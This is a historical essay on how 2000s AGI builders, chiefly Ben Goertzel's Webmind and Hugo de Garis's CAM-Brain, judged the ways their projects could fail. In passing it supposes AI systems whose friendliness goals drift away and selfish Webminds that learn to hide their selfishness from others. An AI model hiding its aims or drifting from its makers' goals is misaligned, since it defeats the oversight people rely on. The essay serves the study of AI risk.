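# How AGI builders of the 2000s reasoned about their own projects failing

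## The people, the mailing lists and the ways a project could fail

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can learn and act across as wide a range of tasks as a person can. In the 2000s a small number of programmers, mathematicians and company founders said openly that they were building one. They worked in start-ups, a nonprofit and a few university posts. They argued on public mailing lists with each other and with people who thought their projects were dangerous. Many of the messages survive, along with essays and design documents, and they show what the builders thought could go wrong with their own projects.

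According to Pei Wang, himself an AGI builder, AI research began with the ultimate aim of building a thinking machine. His online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang 2007), which he still updates, says that several ambitious projects failed to reach this aim and that most researchers turned to narrower problems during the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the general one had proved so hard. Peter Voss, who ran the Los Angeles company Adaptive AI, was blunter in *Implications of Adaptive Artificial General Intelligence, for Legal Rights and Obligations* (Voss 2006). He wrote that researchers had promised to solve the problem in five or ten years and could not, and that AI had become "basically a swear word".

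Narrow work also had a technical advantage. Voss (2002) conceded in *Essentials of general intelligence* that Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if its makers had also designed it to learn language and direct air traffic. His own project gave up that efficiency for the ability to learn new skills without reprogramming. Few others made the same choice. In *Nightline comments on AI*, a mailing-list thread of August 2002, one participant counted thousands of AI researchers and "only a handful of AGI researchers". Wang reported that a 2006 workshop on AGI drew around 40 people.

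The projects were small too. In February 2002 the mathematician Ben Goertzel advertised for help with Novamente, his second attempt at a general AI. Goertzel (2002), in *New Novamente team members sought*, wrote that the team had eight members, in Albuquerque, New York and Brazil, and that newcomers would receive shares because there was no money for salaries. He named three other people on the same mailing list who were moving in roughly his direction: Voss, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the nonprofit Singularity Institute, and Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's who later co-founded DeepMind. Voss was also hiring that December. *Seeking additional team members for AGI project* (Voss, 2002) offered mostly equity and "satisfaction", with a little cash.

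### Where the term came from

The name AGI came from a search for a book title. Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on approaches to powerful AI, provisionally called "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Goertzel (2011) recalled in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that Legg proposed "artificial general intelligence". The editors avoided "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used, because it implied that existing programs were weak and because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for the hypothesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Some years later, Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud, a Maryland researcher, had used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks.

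Goertzel placed this in "2002 or so", which is probably a little late. *Artificial General Intelligence Workshops* quotes a message from December 2001 in which Voss was already inviting people to hear about his company's "AGI model (artificial general intelligence)". Wang dates the start of work on the book to 2001, and Voss wrote a chapter for it, so Voss may well have picked up the phrase there. Goertzel himself still wrote "Real AI" in his advertisement of February 2002, but by May he was asking for comments on *Questions about any Would-Be AGI System* (Goertzel 2002), a questionnaire for comparing designs. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002), a chapter for the book, has both names on its first page, because the book's planned title was by then "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel and Wang also disagree about when the book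 came out, with Goertzel giving 2005 and Wang 2006. These are small slips about a neutral matter, but a builder recalling how worried he once was has more reason to misremember, so messages from the time deserve more weight than later recollections.

There was no agreed test of who was really building AGI. Wang proposed one in 2004 in the Usenet thread *Strong AI research*, replying to a question from Ozkural (2004). A project had to be intended to grow into a thinking machine, to have run for more than five years, and to have a working prototype and publications explaining it. Novamente, begun in 2001, could meet the five-year requirement only if its predecessor counted.

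### Three kinds of failure

A *capability failure* occurs when a project never produces a generally intelligent machine. A team might spend ten years on a program that mines data well but cannot learn any task its programmers did not foresee. All the ambitious early projects on Wang's page ended this way.

A *business failure* happens when a project runs out of money, customers or staff, however good its design. Webmind Inc., Goertzel's company before Novamente, dissolved in April 2001 "for financial reasons" after as many as 45 people had worked on its AI engine.

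*Misbehaviour* means that the project produces a capable machine that acts against its makers' intentions or harms people. Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947) gives a plain example. Its robots have orders "to serve and obey and guard men from harm", which they carry out by interfering with everything people do and lobotomising those who resist. The robots are extremely well engineered, and the harm comes from their goal. Luke Muehlhauser includes the story in his history of such ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

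A project can fail because it runs out of money or because its design would never work, however well funded. Outsiders have trouble telling which is the case, because a project that runs out of money early leaves its design untested. In his advertisement, Goertzel expected his existing team, which divided its time between general AI and data-mining products, to need three to five years to finish building and testing the system. With another five to ten excellent people, he expected it to take one to two. Lack of money could therefore delay the machine without counting as evidence against the design, so a founder could keep believing in the design even after repeated bankruptcies.

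Misbehaviour depends on capability in a stricter way. A machine that does not work cannot take over anything. For a single project the relation is a product of two probabilities:

P(harm) = P(the machine works) × P(it misbehaves, given that it works)

If a builder gives his machine a 1 per cent chance of working, and a 50 per cent chance of misbehaving if it works, the risk of harm is 0.5 per cent. If he raises only the first estimate, to 80 per cent, the risk rises to 40 per cent. Confidence that success is near should therefore increase concern about misbehaviour. A confident builder can stay calm without contradicting himself, but he needs a reason to think a working machine is unlikely to misbehave, for example that the design keeps its goals reliable or that its makers will see faults in time to correct them. A builder who doubts his own design may still fear someone else's. The chance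 of misbehaviour can also depend on business interests. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, warned in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) that even well-meaning institutions might "fatally compromise safety for mildly selfish motives". SIAI was the Singularity Institute.

Outsiders mostly challenged the builders on capability. In the proceedings of the 2006 workshop, Wang and Goertzel replied to eight common objections. Seven were about whether AGI was possible, distinct from existing AI, timely or worth the effort, including the objection that it was nothing but hype. The other was that AGI is dangerous. Wang and Goertzel chose the list, so it shows only which objections they felt they had to answer, but it suggests that builders of the period spent far more time arguing that their machines would work than that they would be safe.

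### Seed AI, takeoff and Friendly AI

How bad misbehaviour could get depended on how fast a machine might improve. A *seed AI* is an AI designed to improve its own code and so become more intelligent. In May 2000, Yudkowsky announced instructions for building one in a message headed *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*. In 2002, Voss described two phases of development. His programmers would first code the basic skills that let the system acquire knowledge for itself, and later the system would understand its own design well enough to improve it deliberately. He wrote in 2006 that people also learn to improve themselves, but that an AGI would have the blueprints to its design, which people lack. Only the later phase involves a machine rewriting itself, so a builder could apply the term "seed AI" to years of work on ordinary learning.

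In a *hard takeoff*, an AI improves itself very quickly from roughly human-level to far greater intelligence. In a soft takeoff, the rise is gradual. In a May 2003 message that Hibbard quoted in his reply, Goertzel treated this distinction as the central division in the safety debate. He argued that government regulation and careful peer review would have time to work if true AI arrived gradually, but not if one project had a radical insight and its system improved itself quickly. He expected something in between, "a semi-hard takeoff, which doesn't really bring much reassurance". Hibbard saw no need to regulate yet, because he thought the first intelligent machines might be decades away and the explosive stage years or decades after that.

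*Friendly AI* is Yudkowsky's 2001 term for AI designed to be and stay beneficial to humans, and for the theory of how to build it. The main text was his book-length *Creating Friendly AI*. He wrote it when he meant to build a seed AI himself, some years before he changed his mind about being ready to build one. Goertzel, then Webmind's chief technology officer, endorsed it as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. So at least some builders knew the safety arguments early and at length.

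### The archives and their limits

Three mailing lists hold most of the discussion. The oldest is the Extropians list, which the Extropy Institute, an organisation of technological optimists, ran from 1991. Its members included Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and they argued about cryonics, nanotechnology, politics and Mars as well as AI. One archive holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, and the successor list brings the total to 256,000, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. The early years are mostly missing, although some posts from 1996 and 1997 have since turned up. Muehlhauser found that subscribers had agreed to keep discussions private until 1998. In January 2001 Atkins, the Singularity Institute's director, asked other members for a fuller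 copy in a message titled *Looking for an archive*.

SL4 was a narrower list about advanced AI and the technological singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence would transform the world. It was running by March 2000, the date of a message that Greg A (2000) quoted in *washington post article*. Yudkowsky, Goertzel, Voss, Legg and Hibbard all took part, so builders and Friendly AI advocates were in direct contact there. Its web archive survives, and one reader reported in *SL4 in more legible format* that he had downloaded every message into a single 128 MiB file.

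The AGI list, agi@v2.listbox.com, was for people designing or building AGI systems, and Wang was directing newcomers to its public archive by 2004. *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, on the website of the theorist Marcus Hutter, also reproduces passages from the list, without names or dates. The tone could be poor. In July 2008 one member told another that his messages made him look more interested in "petty squabbles and personal ego" than in truth, in *Response to Abram Demski message of Monday, July 14, 2008 10:59 AM* (2008). People may have taken firmer positions in such quarrels than they otherwise held.

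The three readerships overlapped. Hibbard (2006) sent one message on AI risk, *Two draft papers*, to SL4, the AGI list, the Extropians' successor list and a transhumanist association. The same opinion on three lists may therefore come from one person. People who enjoyed arguing by email also account for far more of the record than people who preferred to write code.

Much of the rest was never public. Recruits to Novamente had to sign a nondisclosure document before reading the design, a 300-page unpublished manuscript, and the team talked on internal email lists. Voss left out algorithmic details "for reasons of proprietary ownership". Yudkowsky had set up a separate list for people who wanted to bring the singularity about. Its charter, *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), assigned investment requests and business proposals to that list, so discussions of money are especially likely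 to be lost.

People who didn't write about a subject may still have thought about it. Goertzel's advertisement of February 2002 describes a system "capable of initiating a hard takeoff" and does not mention safety. The following month, in *Novamente goal system*, he posted a draft to the same list with a section on Friendly AI and a goal called MaximizeFriendliness. Moderation could also discourage people from raising a subject. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, wrote that SL4 was a "topic focus" list that usually preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics". A builder with elementary doubts about Friendly AI therefore had some reason to keep them to himself.

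### The nine cases

The nine cases are those in which someone pursued general intelligence, or published a design for it, and left enough writing to show what he expected to go wrong and how he answered safety arguments. Seven concern a person or an organisation: Webmind, the brain-builder Hugo de Garis, the Singularity Institute, Novamente, Voss, Hibbard and Legg. One concerns a dispute over AIXI, Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, and one concerns a group of posters on the AGI list. This criterion favours people who wrote a lot. The cases are also not independent. Goertzel led both Webmind and Novamente, Legg had worked for him, and Voss and Yudkowsky wrote for his book, so agreement among them may reflect shared conversation more than separate judgement.

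For each builder, the first question is whether he expected failure to mean a machine that never became intelligent, a company that ran out of money, or an intelligent machine that did harm. The second is how that expectation affected his response when someone argued that the project was unsafe. Several of these people were still making public statements about AI in the 2020s. Those statements are evidence of how their views changed, but weaker evidence of what they believed in the 2000s.

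## Webmind, 1997–2001: a bankruptcy explained by its founder

Webmind Inc. closed on 2 April 2001. A week later, its founder published a long and frank account of the collapse, *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001). He and five co-founders had set out to build and sell the world's first truly intelligent program, but the money ran out when it was, by his estimate, three-quarters finished. He put most of the blame on the business, but included enough technical history for a reader to come to a different conclusion.

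The company was short of money from the start. Its seed capital came in early 1998 from the family of co-founder Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst, and was enough for about three months. Until the AI was finished, the founders planned to live on income from a simpler product that used pieces of it to predict financial markets from the news. A *Wall Street Journal* column then brought in money from wealthy readers, a friend lent a substantial sum, and a small Chicago venture-capital firm invested in early 1999. More than once, money reached the bank only a couple of hours before the payroll cheques had to go out.

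Few of these investors could judge the design. One partner in the Chicago firm used to recommend the company as a "cocktail party investment", because if the machine failed, the buyer could at least talk about having been in on "a really interesting swindle". The funding and its disappearance in 2001 are therefore both poor evidence of whether the design was sound. The money paid for 130 staff at the peak, 60 of them in Brazil.

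### How the program was supposed to think

Goertzel had developed the underlying theory, the psynet model, in four academic books before he founded the company. It treats a mind as a large population of small software agents that recognise patterns in the world and in each other, and create, change and delete other agents. Goertzel expected general intelligence to emerge from their interactions, so no single agent needed to be very intelligent.

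Goertzel explained the mechanism in *Webmind* (2001), a companion article that he revised about two months after the closure. The program's memory was a network of nodes, which stood for things such as concepts and procedures, and links, which stood for relations between them, such as similarity. It had about a hundred types of node and a dozen types of link. Each node had an importance value, which set its share of processor time. Activation spread along the links, so the neighbours of an important node tended to become important too. Agents called wanderers moved around the network, compared the existing links of pairs of nodes, and built new ones. Other processes merged or split nodes to make new concepts, and still others deleted whatever had proved least useful.

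Because memory is finite, the program might keep the generalisation that birds fly and throw away the observations behind it. With no stored case of a falling bird, it would have to infer that birds can fall from the general statements that birds fly and that flying objects can fall. The program also had to learn procedures, which Goertzel called schemas. It would produce candidates by mutating and recombining small programs, and use inference to estimate which served a current goal. This took so much computing power that he planned to spread the work over thousands or even millions of ordinary computers on the Internet.

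Such a design was hard to test in parts. Goertzel argued that a module that reads text or finds causal relations is not intelligent in his sense, and that a mind appears only when the modules work together. A good result from one module was therefore weak evidence that the combined modules would produce a mind.

### "Again, we were almost there"

The first prototype, written in 1994 in the programming language Haskell, did little before it ran out of memory. Goertzel began again in Java in 1997, and the early system found useful correlations between news and market movements. His team also learned from the experiments that a really smart system would need billions of agents, and that making it run across many machines would be a large job in itself.

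In 1999, the team turned to specialised agents, which it grouped into modules for reasoning, language, evolutionary learning and "psyche" (feelings, goals and motivations). When the modules began to work together, Goertzel thought real intelligence was "just around the corner", and even the company's businesspeople started to get excited. But the agents had become too complex for the code that supported them. Goertzel had the Brazilian office, under Cassio Pennachin, rewrite the core from scratch, which took from the autumn of 1999 into early 2000.

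The team also changed its plan for teaching the program language. They had hoped it would learn by extracting patterns from texts, but this did not work very well. Adding rules from linguists' databases helped for some purposes, but they came to think that the program would have to start as a baby and learn by dealing with people in a shared environment. For "Baby Webmind", that environment consisted of files, directories and data. It would understand talk of moving house, for instance, by analogy with moving a file between directories. Goertzel admitted in April 2001 that this part did not work yet.

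Even so, by the end of 2000 he thought the design was complete, nearly all the code was written, and only the teaching remained. "Again, we were almost there," he recalled.

Version 0.5, finished at the start of 2001, was the first in which all the modules ran together, with millions of nodes and billions of links. Goertzel wrote that there were "only two small problems". The system had hundreds of interacting parameters, such as how speculative its inferences should be, and it was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it seriously. At a slowdown of 300 times, for example, a one-minute exchange takes five hours. The slowness also made the parameters harder to tune, because finding good settings takes many experiments.

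One of the Brazilian engineers had just recoded the most critical thought processes, the "cognitive core", in about 5,000 lines of C. The existing system had over 750,000 lines of Java, but most of it handled other jobs, such as communication between machines, and remained useful. Goertzel was newly optimistic and expected the changes to make the system several orders of magnitude faster.

He did not explain how he arrived at three-quarters. It may be a fair estimate of how much of the code the team had written. But the team still had to tune and teach the program, and those stages would determine whether it learned.

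### The diagnosis

Goertzel first cited bad luck. In the summer of 2000 an overseas media company agreed to invest, but it pulled out after eight months of negotiation over details. According to a statement by Webmind Inc., it withdrew while arranging to wire the money. Friends of the chief executive offered replacement funding, but a major part of it fell through when a minor scandal about one of the investors reached the news. Goertzel believed the company would have survived if the media firm had paid. Still, he called it "a cop-out to blame it all on luck", because a tougher company would have been better prepared.

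He then considered whether the company had failed because his own team was too slow. He conceded that a program able to converse at a human level by early 1999 would have saved the business, but he saw no way the research could have gone faster. He argued that creative research is inefficient, and that a team willing to back out of dead ends will look wasteful to an accountant. He wished he had asked in 1998 for five years of funding, as companies designing new chips sometimes get.

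Goertzel thought slow research did not have to kill the company. His example was Cyc, a Cycorp project that had been going since 1984. Its staff were trying to encode everything a ten-year-old knows in a formal mathematical language that a program could use. Goertzel thought they had little to show for it except a very big database, and he admitted he did not know how they had stayed funded.

The comparison with Cyc also counts against Goertzel. Cyc had received 17 years of support and still had not produced a thinking machine, so money and time were evidently not enough. A reader who believes Webmind would have done better with the same support has to share Goertzel's opinion that his design was superior, which is the point in dispute.

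He was hardest on himself about products and marketing. The company never found a "sufficiently sexy spin-off product" to pay for the research. Its Market Predictor was nearly impossible to sell because so many frauds and deluded enthusiasts were offering the same thing. Its Classification System, which sorted documents into categories, was 98 per cent accurate by his figures, compared with 40 to 60 per cent for rival products, but the company still closed few deals for it. He concluded that he should have hired visionary marketers, even if that meant going without a few brilliant engineers. The company also learned too late to charge for help in using the software as well as for the software itself.

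All of these explanations concern money or time. Goertzel treated the thinking machine as late and never seriously considered that it might not work. His picture of the wider field encouraged this, because it implied that money was the main obstacle for anyone who had the right ideas. In the companion article he passed on an estimate by Peter Voss that 80 per cent of people in AI do not believe in general intelligence as a concept, that 80 per cent of the remainder think it impossible or very distant, that 80 per cent of those left work on narrow projects, and that 80 per cent of the rest have the wrong conceptual framework. That leaves 0.16 per cent, and Voss added that nearly all of them lack the resources.

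### The unfinished rocket

Goertzel explained how the closure felt to his engineers by asking readers to imagine 45 people building the world's first rocket. They have made all the components, rebuilt some, and pieced them together. They are about to put on the nosecone when they discover that the ignition could cause explosions and needs changing, which to them "seems like no big deal". Then they run out of money. The investors suggest they build refrigerators. The engineers protest that the rocket is almost done, and the investors reply that it doesn't fly and that something else will need rebuilding after the nosecone.

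The explosions in this story are faults that would wreck the rocket, and nothing around the passage suggests that Goertzel was thinking of an AI that harms people. Webmind's counterpart is presumably the slow core with its hundreds of parameters. It is odd to dismiss ignition, though, because a rocket that may explode when lit is still some way from flying, however many of its components are in place. The analogy also makes Webmind's success seem more certain than it was, since readers in 2001 already knew that rockets can fly.

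The investors' prediction fitted the company's history and soon came true, although Goertzel wrote their lines to make them sound obtuse. In the essay he said the team had briefly feared it would have to rebuild the whole system, then found it would not. By mid-2001 he and fewer than half of the former AI staff were raising donations as a nonprofit, the Real AI Institute. They wrote in their appeal that they had been "bogged down" in technical problems at Webmind and were "starting over".

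### Lack of money or a design that did not work?

The company certainly closed for lack of money. Its customers were laying off staff or delaying purchases, its debts were large, and new investors did not want their money to go to old creditors. It remains uncertain whether the project would have succeeded had the company stayed open.

Several of Goertzel's own facts suggest that it might not have. Most importantly, the team had never tried the decisive step of teaching the system, because it was too slow, so they had no evidence that it could learn as a child does. According to the companion article, they also had not tested all the AI processes in realistic situations or in interesting combinations, for reasons of efficiency. The commercial products would have shown little about general intelligence even if they had sold well. The engineers built the Market Predictor as a simpler system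 after realising that it did not need the full AI engine, and the Classification System used parts of the engine's code alongside other techniques. The engine's main contribution was to export rules about how words and concepts relate, which Goertzel compared to a very clever thesaurus.

Two members of the technical staff found the engine too complicated and left to build thinking machines on their own. One of them expected to need three months, so they may have judged the difficulty no better than Goertzel did.

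The missed deadlines are evidence against Webmind's design, while the financial crash is roughly neutral. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that a design is sound by the probability of the evidence if the design is sound, divided by its probability if the design is unsound. The crash would have hit the company about equally hard in either case, so it should leave the odds roughly unchanged. But suppose a sound design has a 50 per cent chance of producing two false announcements that the work is nearly finished, and an unsound one is certain to produce them. Two such announcements then halve the odds. The numbers are invented, but the odds fall whenever an unsound design is likelier to produce such announcements, and Goertzel's account of the crash cannot cancel the effect of the earlier delays.

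Goertzel's forecasts are the best check because they came with dates. The company's closing statement put completion in mid-2002. In the companion article, he estimated 9 to 24 months if someone paid for the work. The Real AI Institute expected to launch a baby digital mind by the end of March 2002, asked for $500,000, and warned that only the need to eat could stop it. Yet in the February 2002 advertisement for Novamente, he forecast another three to five years and wrote that the team had rethought its approach from scratch.

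The five years of funding he wished he had obtained in 1998 would have run out in 2003, about long enough for the 2001 forecasts but at least two years too short for the 2002 one. By then the team was smaller and divided its time with paid work, which explains part of the delay but not the rethinking of a design he had considered final a year earlier.

The engineers could have gathered better evidence about whether the system was only slow or was unable to learn. They could have given the complete system a very small world, let it run for weeks, and checked whether it learned later lessons faster than earlier ones. They could also have switched off one module at a time to see whether the combination did anything that the parts could not. The C core offered another test, because if it ran several hundred times faster and Baby Webmind still failed to learn, slowness could no longer explain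 the failure. Most of what Goertzel promised in 2001 depended on funding that did not arrive, so those forecasts were never tested.

He acknowledged technical risks, calling the number of parameters "a bit of a worry" and admitting that the objection about insufficient computing power scared him a little. He also feared becoming "the Charles Babbage of AI". Babbage, a nineteenth-century inventor, designed a mechanical computer that was sound but too complicated to build with the technology of his day, so this was a fear of being right too early.

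In practice, he drew a commercial lesson from Webmind's failure. By June 2001 he was seeking investors for Cognitive Bioscience, a start-up with about a dozen former Webmind staff that would sell software for analysing gene and protein data. Many years later, on Episode 3 of *The Jim Rutt Show*, he still described Webmind as a business that had not succeeded and had run out of money when the dot-com boom ended.

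### What he thought a working Webmind might do

Goertzel did not discuss misbehaviour by the program in the essay. Near the end he imagined finishing it in his spare time and releasing it on the Internet "like a Napster with a mind", a reference to a popular file-sharing program of the time. He did not ask whether anyone could stop such a program if it turned out badly.

The omission probably reflects the essay's subject, a bankruptcy, more than Goertzel's opinions, because he had written about dangerous AI while the company was still running. In October 2000 a member of SL4 asked whether he worried about runaway AI. Atkins (2000) forwarded his answer to the Extropians list in *Re*. Goertzel had no "big" concerns about an AI becoming evil through its own motivations, because he thought Internet AIs would not grow up among predators and prey and would do well by being useful to people. He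 did worry about evil humans using AI.

Goertzel attached part of a forthcoming book, in which he mentioned that Webmind's staff had long email discussions of "Webmind morality". The engineers could make a Webmind compassionate by programming its happiness to rise when those around it were happy, and simulations suggested that compassion made a community of Webminds more intelligent. But a single selfish Webmind would have an advantage in such a community, and its success would encourage people to release more. Goertzel ruled out a global authority because nobody owns the Internet. The other Webminds could ostracise selfish ones, but only if they recognised the selfishness, and he expected Webminds to learn to hide it. He offered no solution, though he doubted that the outcome would be war.

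Three months later, in *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, Goertzel (2001) republished his side of an argument with Yudkowsky about whether AIs built to be friendly to humans would stay that way. Goertzel expected AIs to find other AIs more interesting than people, much as people find each other more interesting than they find animals. He also drew on his experiments with genetic algorithms, programs that evolve solutions by selection. He said the starting point hardly matters in these experiments, because a population ends up in whichever stable state is easiest to reach from many directions. If indifference to humans is a stable state that is easier to reach than friendliness, programming the first AIs to be friendly only delays the shift to indifference.

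Yudkowsky objected that evolution needs imperfect copying, and that a Friendly AI would have no reason to permit it. Goertzel replied that an AI might want to test a risky improvement on a clone before applying it to itself. He thought the weight of the friendliness goal would "gradually drift down" until the goal ranked, say, 5,347th. He thought the first AIs able to reproduce without help would probably want friendly offspring, but doubted that the 99th generation would.

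In January 2001 he believed both that his machine was close to working and that its distant descendants might stop caring about people. He stayed calm partly because he did not see "human-ness itself as a virtue" and thought intelligence, love, compassion and creativity could continue in other forms of life. He also pointed out that the arrival of humans had not been the end of other primates.

Goertzel also expected events to move slowly. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re*, reported that Goertzel was thinking of an AI that gained intelligence gradually within a human economy, and hoped to persuade him at least to design for something faster. They had postponed a fuller discussion until each could read the other's latest design documents. In the companion article, Goertzel still thought the rise to superhuman intelligence would take a few years after someone had taught the program to write software.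 Webmind's main goal would be its own happiness, which would increase when the people dealing with it were happy, when it discovered something interesting, or when a user pressed a reward button. His team would adjust this definition by hand as the program matured. This assumes the programmers would keep the time and ability to intervene, and he did not say what would happen once the program was rewriting its own code. The disagreement with Yudkowsky that he stated in that article was about how early self-modification should begin.

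Readers' opinions of how dangerous Goertzel was depended on whether they accepted his account of the bankruptcy. One reader who found the essay years later concluded that the machine had been almost complete and had failed mainly for lack of money. This reader had always been puzzled that the Singularity Institute made Goertzel its director of research, and was more puzzled after reading the essay. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that he and Goertzel each considered the other "mostly harmless". When asked how much of that harmlessness was due to perceived impotence, he answered that all of it was.

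## Hugo de Garis: building artificial brains while predicting a war over them

Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist, lost his project to a bankruptcy a few months after Webmind closed. He had spent eight years on a machine meant to hold an artificial brain. Unlike Goertzel, he warned in books, lectures and television interviews that success in his field would probably lead to a war that killed billions, but he kept building artificial brains.

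De Garis was already worried about this before he had the machine. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), an essay he wrote in May 1989, he predicted computers with millions or billions of artificial neurons and expected them to become the main issue in world politics. "Artilect", short for "artificial intellect", was his word for a machine of godlike intelligence. He usually called his work brain building, not AGI, but he expected its later products to clean houses, teach children, hold conversations and advise economists.

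### Evolving a brain in hardware

De Garis bred his circuits with a genetic algorithm instead of designing them, a method he explained in *The Artilect War* (de Garis 2001), a draft of the book he published in 2005. For his doctorate in Brussels he used networks of 16 simulated neurons, each connected to every neuron including itself, for a total of 256 connections. Eight bits encoded the strength of each connection, so a string of 2,048 bits described a whole network. The program started with a population of random strings, let each network move a pair of stick legs on a screen, and measured how far the legs walked. It copied the best strings with small random changes, discarded the worst, and repeated this hundreds of times until the legs walked well.

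He then evolved separate networks, or modules, for other behaviours, for detecting signals, and for deciding when to switch from one behaviour to another. He thought enough connected modules would deserve the name "artificial brain". But his computer slowed noticeably after about a dozen modules. In 1992 an engineer told him about programmable chips, which rewire themselves according to a string of bits. De Garis saw that he could evolve that string, so that selection would run in the circuits at electronic speed.

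The following year he moved to ATR, a telecommunications research laboratory in Kyoto, and announced that he would build a brain of a billion neurons by 2001. Most researchers then worked with networks of tens or hundreds of neurons. He called the project CAM-Brain, after the cellular automata machine in which the brain would grow. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change state at each clock tick according to their neighbours' states. His three-dimensional version needed about 60,000 rules, far too many to put into chips. In 1996 a student, Felix Gers, devised a much simpler model, and Michael Korkin, an engineer in Colorado, began turning it into hardware.

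*Using Evolvable Hardware Techniques to Build a 75 Million Neuron Artificial Brain* (de Garis and Korkin, 2001) described the finished CAM-Brain Machine, which had 72 programmable chips. Each module grew inside a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells, with room for about 1,000 neurons, whose branches spread from cell to cell as the evolved string directed. The machine then sent signals through the module and scored the output against a target a person had specified. It could test tens of thousands of candidate circuits in about a second. Up to 64,000 successful modules would go into a gigabyte of memory, and human "brain architects" would decide how to connect them. The machine could update this memory at 130 billion cells a second, fast enough to control a robot.

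The robot was to be a life-sized kitten with 23 motors and hundreds of behaviours. De Garis chose it to silence sceptics, because anyone watching it should be able to see that "it has a brain behind it". He and Korkin expected it to be running around the laboratory in about two years.

Although the hardware was fast, people still had a great deal of work to do. De Garis and Korkin allowed half an hour per module for someone to think up its function and scoring rule, or 32,000 hours for the full set. The scoring rules also limited what a module could learn. Goertzel's profile *Hugo de Garis* pointed out that the user had to specify exactly which outputs the network should produce for given inputs, and that learning to deal with other minds does not fit that form. Even on suitable tasks, the results were modest. In one published example, the best module followed its target curve fairly well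 for a limited time and then strayed from it, so longer movements would need several modules working in turn.

### What he delivered

In *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, the abstract of a talk at George Mason University, de Garis reported circuits containing 10 million neurons and expected to reach a billion on time. Broderick (1997) checked whether de Garis was on schedule, then passed the same forecast to the Extropians list in *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara soon lowered the target in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, which planned 32,000 modules and up to 40 million neurons, with the kitten's brain to follow in 1999.

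By early 2001 there were four machines, each able to hold 75 million neurons. De Garis wrote that this was "only one order of magnitude off" the billion he had promised. The comparison is generous, because 75 million was the memory's capacity and he had not yet built a brain to fill it. His team was still evolving single modules, such as one that detected whether a line was moving up or down. Some modules failed to evolve, and no theory explained why. The team had yet to connect tens, then hundreds, then thousands of modules, so his central idea, that enough modules would add up to a brain, was as untested as Webmind's ability to learn.

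De Garis blamed the delays on his ATR manager's limit of one person per project, Korkin's small budget, and the manufacturer's withdrawal of the chip the machine depended on. Korkin had to fight for the remaining chips and then test them himself. ATR cut its staff at the end of 1999, and de Garis moved to Starlab, a private research laboratory in Brussels.

Broderick (2002) relayed his account of what happened at Starlab to the Extropians list in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*. Starlab bought a machine for half a million dollars, but its first building had poor air-conditioning, and the power often failed when someone switched the machine on. The machine worked after the laboratory moved, but de Garis thought the chief executive had by then decided it was a dud. The chief executive had not paid for it in full, and the designer switched it off over the Internet. De Garis had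 seen it running for about a month. He had $100,000 of his own money in Starlab and did not press the chief executive to pay. He left for his summer conferences expecting a loan to settle the matter, but Starlab went bankrupt.

This is one side of a bitter quarrel, but it is clear enough that a business failure left the larger design untested. De Garis concluded that he should never again depend on someone who could turn off his hardware. He also thought the loss would matter little in the long run, because chips were improving so fast that he would have needed a new machine every five years anyway.

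De Garis was franker than Goertzel about how far he was from general intelligence. "We still haven't a clue how the brain works," he told Goertzel, and he thought real AI was many decades away. He expected his own machines to be primitive and their successors to become godlike after his death.

De Garis moved to Utah State University, where he and Batty presented software for running a 10,000-module brain on an ordinary PC (*MULTI-MOD*, 2004). He later went to Xiamen University in China and won 3 million yuan for a four-year project to build a "China-Brain" of 15,000 modules, less than a quarter of the number planned for the kitten. *The China-Brain Project* (de Garis, Zhou and colleagues) put the budget at 10.5 million yuan and the size at 10,000 to 50,000 modules. Goertzel co-wrote that report and a later chapter, *The China Brain Project* (de Garis, Chen and Goertzel 2011), which still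 described the brain as in preparation, although de Garis had retired in late 2010.

By then he was part of the AGI community. The proceedings of the first AGI conference, held in Memphis in March 2008, included *The Artilect War* (de Garis 2008), a short version of his war prediction. Wang and Goertzel helped edit the proceedings. In the paper, de Garis told his fellow technologists that they were creating the problem, and gave the China-Brain as his example.

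### How the war would start

The argument begins with computing power. In the conference paper, de Garis gave the brain 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, every connection carrying about 10 bits a second:

10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹⁶ bits a second

De Garis expected computers to store one bit on a single atom by about 2020, but memory chips that year still used far more than one atom per bit. He calculated that a hand-held machine with one-atom bits could process roughly 10⁴⁰ bits a second, a trillion trillion times as many as the brain. This figure measures switching speed, not intelligence. He acknowledged that supercomputers were already close to the brain's rate without being intelligent, and relied on future neuroscience to supply what was missing.

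De Garis thought that as household robots improved, people would begin to ask how clever the machines should be allowed to become. "Cosmists" would want to build artilects as the next stage of evolution, almost as a religious duty. "Terrans" would oppose this because nobody could guarantee that an artilect would not treat people as people treat mosquitoes. They would accept no risk of extinction, so they would insist that nobody ever build an artilect. If Cosmists persisted, Terrans would consider themselves justified in killing millions of them to save billions of people. Terrans would have to attack early, since they could not win once artilects existed. Cosmists would expect this and arm themselves.

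In this scenario, people cause the harm. De Garis allowed that the chance of artilects exterminating humanity "may be remote", but he called a major war over them almost certain. Unlike machine misbehaviour, the war would not require a working artilect. It could kill billions if enough people believed that one was close, even if the design would never have worked.

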